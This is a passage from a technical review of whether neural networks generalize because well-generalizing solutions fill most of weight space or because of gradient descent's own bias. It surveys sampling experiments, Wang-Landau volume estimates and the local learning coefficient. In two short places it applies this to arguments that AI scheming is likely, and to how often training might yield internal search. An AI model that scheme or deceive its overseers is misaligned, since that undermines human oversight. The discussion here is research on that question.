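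Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, give the general form of this count and explain when it would fail. If a function's description is a string of bits that ends at a marker, any bits can follow the marker, like comments that pad a short program, so short descriptions account for a large share of the fixed-length strings. If every string must stop at the marker, each description counts once and short descriptions lose this advantage. The bias toward them therefore comes from the unused space, and a network with no unused weights would not have it.

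### From redundancy to generalization

The count also limits how many examples guess and check needs. Suppose that the five-unit function produced the labels. Guess and check stops no later than the draw that hits this function, so on average it tries at most 1 ÷ P(f) candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs has a chance below 0.9ᴺ of getting N random examples right, and 0.9ᴺ is less than e^(−0.1N). The chance that any of the candidates is this bad and still fits is therefore at most about e^(−0.1N) ÷ P(f). To keep it below 1%, one needs

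N ≥ 10 × (ln(1 ÷ P(f)) + ln 100) ≈ 10 × (196.8 + 4.6) ≈ 2,014

So about 2,000 examples, or 0.2% of the roughly one million possible inputs, are enough for guess and check to reach 10% error with 99% confidence. The number of draws varies by chance. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a stricter formula that accounts for this variation, and it gives about 2,130 examples.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe guess and check as, in effect, choosing from a finite list of about 1 ÷ P(f) candidates. The number of examples the formula gives depends on the length of this list, not on how many functions the network could compute. Counting every setting of the weights as a separate candidate would give about 23,100 examples, and treating all Boolean functions as equally likely would give 7.3 million, seven times the number of possible inputs.

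More data also makes bad solutions rarer among those that fit. Buzaglo and colleagues also show that with 4,000 examples, the share of fitting networks with more than 10% error is almost certainly below 4 in 10¹⁵. Guess and check is still impractical, since it might need around 10⁸⁵ draws.

The reduction in constrained weights is smaller in deeper networks, because unused units in one layer send signals to the next. Every connection from an unused unit to a useful one has to be zero, so the number of constrained weights in each layer is roughly the width of the small network times the width of the large one. Some designs also give each unit a scale factor, and setting it to zero switches the whole unit off. The number of constrained weights is then the size of the small network plus two for each unit in the large one.

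All of these guarantees assume that some small network gives the correct labels. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate how small it would have to be for their bound to match real error rates on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 30% error, it could have an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. They cannot tell whether such a network exists. The assumption looks demanding, since they note that no network has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. Their version of the guarantee for small networks that make some mistakes needs many more examples when the target error is low.

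### The "deep lifts" theorem

The simple count doesn't work for real networks, because their weights vary almost continuously. If five units must have exactly the right real-valued weights, the probability of drawing them is zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights.

They consider a large network with W units in each of D layers, and weights and biases between −M and M. The learner draws uniformly from all the settings that match n training examples to within a small tolerance τ. The theorem has these assumptions:

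- the training inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution over a bounded region, and the labels contain no errors;
- some smaller ReLU network, with width w < W, depth d ≤ D and weights in the same range, comes within τ/2 of the true function on every input that can occur.

Then, with high probability, the chance that the drawn network is off by more than τ on a new input is at most of order

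w × d × W × D ÷ n

apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. If a network with 3 layers of 10 units can do the task, and the large network has 10 layers of 1,000 units, the product w × d × W × D is 300,000. The large network has roughly W²D weights, which is 10 million. The learner does not need to know the size of the smaller network, and the bound holds for whichever suitable network gives the best result.

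The proof uses "deep lifts", which embed the small network in the large one. Each weight copied from the small network may vary within a narrow interval around its original value. The extra units get strongly negative biases, so ReLU sets their output to zero. Their outgoing weights can then take any value between −M and M, and these free weights make up most of the weights in a much larger network. Together, the lifts fill a large volume of weight space. For each badly generalizing network, the chance of fitting all the data by luck shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

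The copied weights can vary only if small changes to them leave the output nearly the same. In a deep network the effect of such changes can grow exponentially from layer to layer, which is why the factor d appears in the rate. Madhow and Wang show that this factor can be much smaller for networks that are less sensitive to the changes.

The result also covers the case where an adversary corrupts m of the training labels. The large network must fit the false labels too, so the proof adds units that produce a narrow spike at each corrupted point and leave the rest of the function nearly unchanged. The error bound then becomes roughly W × (wD + m) × d ÷ n. For wide networks, this bound tolerates few wrong labels, because it includes the fraction of wrong labels multiplied by W. If the network is 1,000 units wide, the bound becomes uninformative once about one label in a thousand is wrong, even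 ignoring the other factors.

Madhow and Wang call uniform drawing the "dumbest possible" learning rule and say the main limitation of their work is that the rule is unrealistic. They chose it because it adds no bias of its own, so any generalization must come from the architecture and the data.

### Simple for one architecture, and not always wanted

Random networks almost never compute some functions that have short descriptions. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, takes one line of code, but flipping any single input changes its value. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, prove that random deep networks typically compute functions that are insensitive even to large changes in their inputs. Such functions are simple by many measures, but De Palma et al. point out that not all simple functions are insensitive.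 Parity is simple but sensitive, so a random deep network is very unlikely to compute it.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that this problem is general. Description length depends on the choice of language, and a function that is short in one language can be long in another. Counting parameters does not help. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, yet for any number n, there are n points that these curves can separate into two groups in every possible way. Classical learning theory avoids the problem by measuring the flexibility of a whole class of functions, and its theorems connect low flexibility to reliable generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. In their view, calling a network's preference "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the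 data look like an established principle.

The theorems on random drawing are consistent with this diagnosis, since they assume that a small network of the right kind can label the data. The search-space argument still fails despite the objection, because it depends on functions being about equally likely, and sampling has shown that they are not. The objection applies to anyone who goes further and uses what seems simple to a person to predict what a network will learn, including those who argue that scheming is likely because the goals behind it are simple.

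A function that is simple for the network may still be the wrong one. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits next to a band of colour. The label was a number that matched both the digit and the colour's intensity, so a network could fit the training data using either. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures in which only one of the two matched the label. Networks that were strongly biased towards simple functions relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest for networks biased towards functions of intermediate complexity, and lower for those biased towards more complex ones.

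## Does gradient descent find what random sampling would find?

Guess and check returns each function that fits the training data with a probability equal to its volume, the share of the fitting weight space that computes it. Engineers use gradient descent, which could return these functions with quite different probabilities. Suppose two functions fit the data, and 99% of the fitting weight settings compute the first. Guess and check will return the first function 99 times in 100. If gradient descent does too, the architecture and the data determine what training finds, and the optimizer only finds it faster. If gradient descent usually returns the second function, it has an inductive bias of its own, which researchers call the implicit bias of the optimizer.

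According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize because well-generalizing solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data. An optimizer with no bias toward those solutions would then usually find one anyway. The hypothesis is about the total volume of good solutions, which is separate from local volume, the size of the region around one trained network. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that each good solution may occupy only a small region, provided there are many of them.

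### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues compared the two probabilities function by function. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions. They trained the network from a million random starting points, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each function came up. For other settings they used between 10,000 and a million runs.

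Fitting 10,000 images by guess and check is infeasible, so the researchers estimated what it would find. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of images approach a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images correlate. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels gives an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of functions that guess and check would return.

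The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions out of 10³⁰ accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD, even though only about one function in 10²⁵ makes three or fewer mistakes on 100 images. The two methods' probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

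Mingard and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can end up near a random draw, even though it follows slopes, because more starting points lead to functions with a larger volume in parameter space. They expect this to work only when volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude that nothing else about the optimizer can outweigh the difference.

They tested this by giving 20% of the training images random labels, which shrinks the differences in volume. The error rose to 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. Training still found the high-volume functions, but most runs ended at functions that random sampling would hardly ever return.

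Even with clean labels, the optimizer's settings made some difference. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Random sampling has no batch size, so this effect must come from the optimizer. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why networks generalize at all from how to tune one that already does, so they call such effects second-order. The increase matters a lot to an engineer, but it is small next to the 50% error of a typical function that fits the data.

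### Guessing the weights of a real network

The Gaussian process calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided this approximation by sampling weights at random. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a little over 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network correctly labelled every image in a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes, such as two different digits. The network was flexible enough to fit its training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Random sampling nevertheless reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and the researchers proposed the volume hypothesis to explain it.

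The comparison depended on how Chiang and colleagues grouped the networks. Two networks can both label every training image correctly and still have different losses, because one assigns higher probabilities to the correct labels. They rescaled the weights to make the losses comparable, then compared random and trained networks only within the same narrow range of loss. They acknowledge in slides about the work that SGD would do much better without this grouping, since most of the random networks have higher losses. If lower loss is part of what SGD contributes, the grouping removes that contribution from the comparison.

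Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the starting weights, whose size affects how SGD compares with guess and check. They trained LeNet on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks for each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD averaged 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

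The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because these networks have ReLU units and no biases, so doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs without changing which class gets the higher score. But the scale matters a great deal for SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero when the network first gets every label right. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training in effect stops. Chiang and colleagues had therefore compared random sampling with a form of SGD that stopped early.

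Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training images perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So better solutions exist, but they fill only a small part of the weight space that fits the training images. This is evidence against the strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which SGD adds almost nothing. It doesn't show that volume is unimportant, because guess and check still achieves about 33 of the 46 percentage points that properly tuned SGD gains over coin tossing, which would score about 50%.

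### Wide margins

In these experiments, SGD found networks with wider margins than guess and check did, meaning the training images were farther from the boundary where the network changes its answer. Guess and check accepts any network that gets the labels right, however narrowly.

A single unit that separates two classes with a straight line shows why gradient descent widens margins. Its usual loss for one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is positive if the answer is right and grows with the distance from the line and the size of the weights. Once every answer is right, larger weights reduce the loss further, so the weights keep growing. Suppose m is 1 for one example and 2 for another. When the weights are ten times as large, m is 10 and 20, and the losses are about e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻²⁰. The first loss is about 22,000 times the second, so nearly all of the slope comes from the example closest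 to the line, and each step moves the line away from it.

Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a proof by Soudry and colleagues that this process converges to the line with the largest possible margin. Convergence is very slow, because the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ log(number of steps). Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Most of the examples get a good margin much sooner.

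Theorists have proved less about more realistic networks. In deep networks without activation functions, gradient descent still maximizes the margin and also drives the weight matrices of all but the last layer towards rank 1, so each of those layers passes on only one combination of its inputs. For some ReLU networks, theorists have proved that training approaches a point that meets necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but that point may not be the maximum. Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of networks with residual connections, such as modern language models, was not well understood.

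### A case where guessing provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem simple enough to prove theorems about. The learner has to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In the experiments, the table is 5 by 5 and the learner gets 15 sums, so infinitely many tables fit. The hidden table has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, and nine numbers are enough to determine it. A learner that favours low rank can therefore recover it. The network represents its answer as a product of several matrices, with activation functions between them in some versions. The network's depth is the number of matrices, and its width is their inner size.

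Guess and check gets worse at this task as the network gets wider. Each entry of the product is a sum over many random terms, and with enough terms the entries behave like independent normal variables. The observed sums then carry no information about the unobserved ones. Alexander and colleagues prove that, in the limit, guess and check generalizes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For one such case, with two matrices and no activation function, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent recovers the table with low error if it starts from small random weights and the sums are suitably chosen. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, this is the first problem in which anyone has proved that guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

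Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, so it is close to rank 1 before any data is used. For networks without activation functions, Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance that guess and check fits the sums but fails to generalize shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth.

Both proofs hold only under narrow conditions. The result on width needs an activation function whose graph is symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, which excludes ReLU. It also holds the required training loss fixed as the width grows, and guess and check might still work under a stricter requirement. The result on depth assumes a rank-1 table and rescales the random weights in a way that the result on width does not.

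The width result is consistent with the success of Mingard's very wide networks on MNIST. Alexander and colleagues test the learner only on sums that are orthogonal to (mathematically independent of) the ones it has seen. In MNIST, new images resemble old ones, and a wide random network tends to give similar outputs for similar images.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Guess and check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen images, so physicists have adapted methods that measure how many arrangements of a material's particles have a given energy. They treat the weights as the particles and the loss or the number of errors as the energy. The entropy of a group of networks is then the logarithm of its volume.

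Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. The task was to tell black points from red ones on the two arms of a spiral, given 20 training examples of each. Networks trained with Adam classified between 71% and 78% of new points correctly. The volume-weighted average over all networks with the same training loss was higher, between 83% and 87%, so the optimizer's own bias hurt generalization in this task.

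In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to four tasks. They used molecular dynamics, which simulates particles moving under forces. Using the slope of the loss as the force makes the exploration more efficient. Most of their networks were tiny. At low training loss, the typical network by volume generally matched or beat those that SGD found, although the advantage faded in a network 1,000 units wide. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

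Zhang, Shang and colleagues used the same kind of method in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) and found a larger advantage in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. They compare the early stage to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as glass. Gradient descent lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets trapped in a solution that generalizes badly, even though better solutions fill more of the space.

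These results support the opposite conclusion from Peleg and Hein's. Pakman and colleagues suspected the amount of data explained the difference, since Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues had used far more relative to their tasks. They tested intermediate amounts with networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. The base network had 75,958 weights, a deeper one 76,282, and a wider one 151,862. Each learned to sort MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing into ten classes from 30, 300 or 600 images.

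They measured the volumes with the Wang-Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through the weight settings and keeps an estimate of the volume for each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy:

1. Start with the same estimate for every combination.
2. Flip a few weights at random, here between three and nine, and work out the new accuracies.
3. If the new combination has a smaller estimated volume than the current one, accept the change. Otherwise, accept it with probability (current estimate ÷ new estimate). If the new estimate is 1,000 times larger, for instance, accept one time in 1,000.
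4. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time in the combinations with the most weight settings. Step 3 penalizes those combinations, and the penalty that makes the walk visit every combination equally often is that combination's volume, up to a constant. To save time, the researchers ran several walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange positions. The runs with 300 or 600 images still took between 274 and 645 hours, with up to nearly a billion steps per walk.

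Among networks with no training errors, the volume peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so guess and check would almost always find a network with close to that accuracy. The table compares this peak with the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on all the images at once (GD) and in small batches (SGD). Each cell gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, in the order random sampling / GD / SGD.

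| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
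| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base network on MNIST, GD's lead over random sampling falls from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 16.6 with 300 and 13.5 with 600. Between 30 and 300 images, the lead shrinks in every comparison, for both GD and SGD. Between 300 and 600, it shrinks in eight of the twelve comparisons and grows in the other four. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce. With more data, the networks that fit become more alike, and the typical one gets closer to what gradient descent finds.

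The trend is real, but it does not fully settle the dispute. Random sampling does worse in all 36 comparisons, so none of them reproduces the cases in which it wins. Some of the narrowing of the gap is also inevitable as accuracies approach 100%. If we count errors instead, the randomly drawn base network on MNIST makes 1.7 times as many as the GD network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio is higher with 600 images than with 30 for all three MNIST networks, and lower for all three Fashion-MNIST networks. The number of examples cannot fully explain the difference, since random sampling won on Zhang's spiral with only 40 points. Forty points cover a flat spiral much more thoroughly than 30 images cover the ways of writing ten digits, so what matters may be how tightly the data constrain the answer.

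The experiments also gave conflicting results on architecture. Greater width usually helped random sampling in Pakman's networks, made almost no difference in Peleg and Hein's, and hurt it in Zhang's spiral and Alexander's tables. Greater depth helped in the spiral and the tables, hurt in Peleg and Hein's networks, and had mixed effects in Pakman's. These results don't support the rule that gradient descent behaves like random sampling in large networks, because width and depth have different effects.

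### From small networks to language models

All of these designs lack something that large models have. The Gaussian process has infinite width, guess and check can handle only a handful of images, and the Wang-Landau experiments used weights with two possible values. Pakman and colleagues say they did not aim to model modern large-scale training. Language models also learn from text in which the same opening can continue in many ways. That is closer to Mingard's experiment with random labels, where the match was poor, than to the one with clean labels.

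The experiments show that networks can generalize a fair amount without gradient descent. In the image experiments, random sampling did far better than chance, and it would have been close to chance if the fitting functions were all equally likely. The experiments also show that the optimizer can change the result substantially, in either direction. An estimate from volume alone of how likely a large model is to have some property therefore needs a correction of unknown size.

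The correction could be especially large for rare or internal properties. A million training runs are too few to estimate the frequency of a function that turns up once in a billion. Mingard and colleagues also counted two networks as the same whenever they gave the same labels to 100 images, so a network that searches for its answers could be counted as the same as one that looks them up. Even if training and random sampling produced each set of labels about equally often, they could differ in how often they produce internal search.

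Even if gradient descent and random sampling agreed perfectly on which functions they find, that would not explain the speed of training. Guess and check needs 1 ÷ P(S) draws on average, where P(S) is the chance that a random network fits the training data. P(S) does not affect how often guess and check returns one fitting function rather than another, so gradient descent could return each function as often as guess and check does and still be faster by any factor.

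Guessing already took far more computation than SGD in Peleg and Hein's small experiments. Coin tosses would label 32 images correctly about once in four billion attempts, and each further image doubles the number of attempts needed. Random networks do not match these odds exactly, but Peleg and Hein found that the number of guesses needed also grew exponentially. Their SGD runs on 32 images took 960 steps. For the small language model that Scherlis and Belrose examined, guessing would take around 10 to the power of 360 million draws. In Mingard's results, training resembles a random draw from the networks that already fit the data, and guess and check would need all those attempts to make one such draw. A proponent of the search-space argument therefore cannot use these results to show that training finds networks "as if by chance".

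## Measurements of the loss landscape

Scherlis and Belrose studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the chance that weights drawn from the distribution engineers use for starting values would give a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained model, and got about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

"Almost exactly" means within 0.01 nats of KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the next token, weighted toward tokens the trained model considers likely. Ratios above and below 1 largely cancel in this average, so at 0.01 nats the two models' probabilities for a token still typically differ by about 15%. Scherlis and Belrose measured the divergence on 20 passages totaling 10,926 tokens.

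The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all settings of the weights. Nobody can map all of it for a network of useful size. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that visiting every setting of just 100 two-valued weights would take more than 10¹³ years at one setting per nanosecond. For larger networks, researchers usually start from a trained network and measure the loss at nearby settings of its weights.

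### The volume around a trained network

Local volume is the share of weight space around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose estimate it like this:

1. Pick a random direction from the trained weights.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the behaviour has changed by the permitted amount.
3. Repeat this for many directions (between 100 and 3,000 in their experiments) and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to rⁿ.
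4. Weight each part of the region by how likely the starting distribution is to land there. Without this step, the volume would often be infinite, because some changes to the weights never affect behaviour.

The weak point is the average in step 3. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But almost every random direction points partly along the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid after about 1.4 units. A volume estimate from 100 random directions would be too small by more than 800 orders of magnitude.

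The method is unbiased, so the average of endlessly many estimates would be correct, because it would include the very rare directions that line up with the long axes. Since the estimates are never negative, the chance that one is 1,000 or more times too high is at most 1 in 1,000. In practice, then, the result is a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling more often along weights that have little effect and correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these weights from the records of past gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps. This raised the estimate for Pythia, but they say it is still unclear how close the new estimate is to the true value.

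The Pythia figure corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, although engineers commonly store such models with 16 bits per weight. Some of the excess may arise because training moves weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces, but underestimating the volume would also raise the figure. Such an error would hardly matter to the search-space argument, because even if the exponent were 1,000 times too large, the chance would still be 1 in 10 to the power of 360,000.

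Pythia's local volume also shrank over the course of training. As the model improved, it became less and less likely as a random draw.

### Bad networks next to good ones

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller local volume, even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike. It had the larger volume for much of the training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

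The poisoning method comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), whose experiment Belrose and Pope cite against the counting argument for overfitting. The researchers trained a network to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. They then started poisoned training from the weights that SGD had reached after every tenth pass through the data, and each time found a bad network nearby, with a test score below 53%. SGD had passed close to such networks along its whole path to a solution that scored 98.5%.

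Huang and colleagues explain this by volume. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network got 97.1% of new images right and a poisoned one 28.2%, although both classified every training image correctly. The region around the normally trained network was at least 10^10,000 times as large as the region around the poisoned one. In a network with 270,000 weights, a region only 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume. The volume estimates also come from random directions, so the comparison assumes that the estimation errors are similar for good and bad networks.

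Networks that generalize poorly lie in smaller low-loss regions of weight space because their class boundaries run very close to the training points. Some points are in tiny pockets surrounded by the other class, and a slight change in the weights puts them on the wrong side of the boundary.

SGD's tendency to find wide minima can also make it miss a good solution. Huang and colleagues arranged red and blue dots in rings that a circle could separate. When they narrowed the gap between the inner rings, SGD stopped finding the circle and instead drew irregular boundaries around some of the red dots. The circle was still a simple solution, but with the narrower gap it worked only if the weights were almost exactly right.

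### The local learning coefficient

A volume depends on how much change the researcher permits. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, instead uses the rate at which the volume shrinks as the permitted change gets smaller. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within c of the trained network's loss. For small c,

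V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed as a measure of a network's complexity.

Two networks with two weights each, x and y, show how it works:

- If the loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below c form a disc of radius √c. Its area is πc, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is x², the value of y makes no difference. The settings with loss below c form a strip of width 2√c. If y can range from −1 to 1, its area is 4√c, so λ = ½.

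Dividing c by 100 removes 99% of the disc but only 90% of the strip. Each weight that the data determine adds ½ to λ, and each irrelevant weight adds nothing, so a network of d weights that all matter has λ = d/2. Intermediate values are also possible. Lau and colleagues give the example of x²y⁴, which is zero along both axes and very low near them, and has λ = ¼.

To estimate λ for a real network, they run a noisy version of gradient descent that starts at the trained weights and includes a pull back towards them. They then compute

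λ ≈ n × (average loss during the run − loss at the trained weights) ÷ ln n

where n is now the number of training examples. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) all led to a lower coefficient and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to almost zero in most of these runs, so it could not have revealed the difference. This is further evidence that the optimizer's settings affect which solution training reaches.

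Scherlis and Belrose got a different result for Pythia. The volumes they estimated shrank roughly as c^(n/2), where n is the number of weights, which is the rate expected if every weight mattered. They suggest this is because they measured changes in behaviour instead of loss, or because the starting distribution cuts off the flat directions. Their sampling may also contribute. If half the weights are irrelevant, λ is n/4, but a typical random direction still leaves the region at a distance proportional to √c, so the estimated volume shrinks as c^(n/2).

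Researchers have since applied the coefficient to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists some open problems at that size. The method had no reference for how far the noisy run may move from the trained weights, and nobody had separated the coefficient from the Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters.

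### Flat regions and good networks

These findings fit a popular idea that networks in flat regions, where the loss changes little when the weights do, generalize better than those in sharp ones. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) objects that flatness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second weight. Changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 100 and 0.01 leaves the function the same. But adding 0.01 to the second weight changes the output by 1% in the first version and doubles it in the second. Rescaling the weights further can make the same function look arbitrarily sharp.

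Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum lies in a region of infinite volume where the loss stays nearly constant, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the other's by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so each minimum has infinitely many equivalent copies. All minima are therefore equally flat when flatness is measured by volume.

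Each method answers the objection differently. Huang and colleagues scale their random directions to the size of the weights. Scherlis and Belrose use the starting distribution, which gives every region a finite probability and rarely produces a pair like 100 and 0.01. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables.

Even a good measure of flatness would not fully explain generalization. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks. In some cases, they proved that flatness leads to generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalized badly, and algorithms that look for flat regions failed to find networks that generalized well. In a third group, some flat networks generalized badly but the algorithms still found ones that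 generalized well, which flatness alone cannot explain.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 MNIST digits. For each network, they measured the volume of the region around its weights that still fits the smallest set. The network trained on 60,000 images had a far smaller region than the one trained on 60, yet it classified 97.7% of new digits correctly, compared with 67.5% for the other. The better solution also fits those 60 images perfectly, but training on them alone does not find it.

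Adding images shrinks almost every region, and the regions around bad solutions shrink faster. A region that was relatively small can therefore become the largest one left. In the MNIST experiments, the radius of the region that training found fell roughly as the number of images to the power of −0.18. A thousandfold increase in data reduces the radius to about 28% and multiplies the volume by 0.28 raised to the power of the number of weights. Mislabelled images shrank the regions more than the same number of correctly labelled ones, which suggests that most sharp solutions are bad and a few are very good.

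The pattern was weaker on the spiral task and in modular arithmetic, where training sometimes ended in smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. In one arithmetic experiment with grokking, the local volume fell steadily while accuracy on new problems stayed low and then jumped. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Shang and colleagues' finding that generalizing solutions fill more of the space in grokking. Both can be true if the generalizing solutions are spread across very many small regions.

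The MNIST result means that the rarity of a solution, which the search-space argument relies on, depends on the training data. Someone who measured the volumes with 60 images would correctly conclude that training on 60 images will not find the 97.7% network, but that conclusion would be wrong for training on 60,000.

### Random changes to a pretrained model

The experiments so far mostly measure how far one can move from a trained network without changing what it does. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random move improves the network. They took language models that had finished pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and added a small random number to every weight. They repeated this 1,000 times per model and tested the results on reasoning tasks. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of changes that improved a score rose steadily with model size,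 from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most of the improved networks were specialists, so a change that helped with mathematics might hurt in chemistry.

They turned this into a training method that makes 5,000 random changes to the model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50, and takes a majority vote of the changed models' answers. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods, including the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, with the same amount of training computation. Recording which 50 of the 5,000 changes to keep takes only about 400 bits. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that finding the much smaller Pythia model from scratch would take 1.2 billion bits.

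Without pretraining, the method scored close to zero at every size. The method did not help GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion parameters, and the gains began to grow quickly only at about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola compare the search in small models to looking for a needle in a haystack, and call the region around a large model's weights a thicket of solutions.

The method's success overstates how much the changes add to a model's abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a strict checker rejects correct answers in the wrong format. Fixing the format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of one model's gain, and newly solved problems for 12.3. The success also depends heavily on the vote, since the single best guess did much worse than the best 50 together. The reinforcement learning methods improved with voting too, but the usual comparison gave them only one answer per question.

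### The same gains with frozen weights

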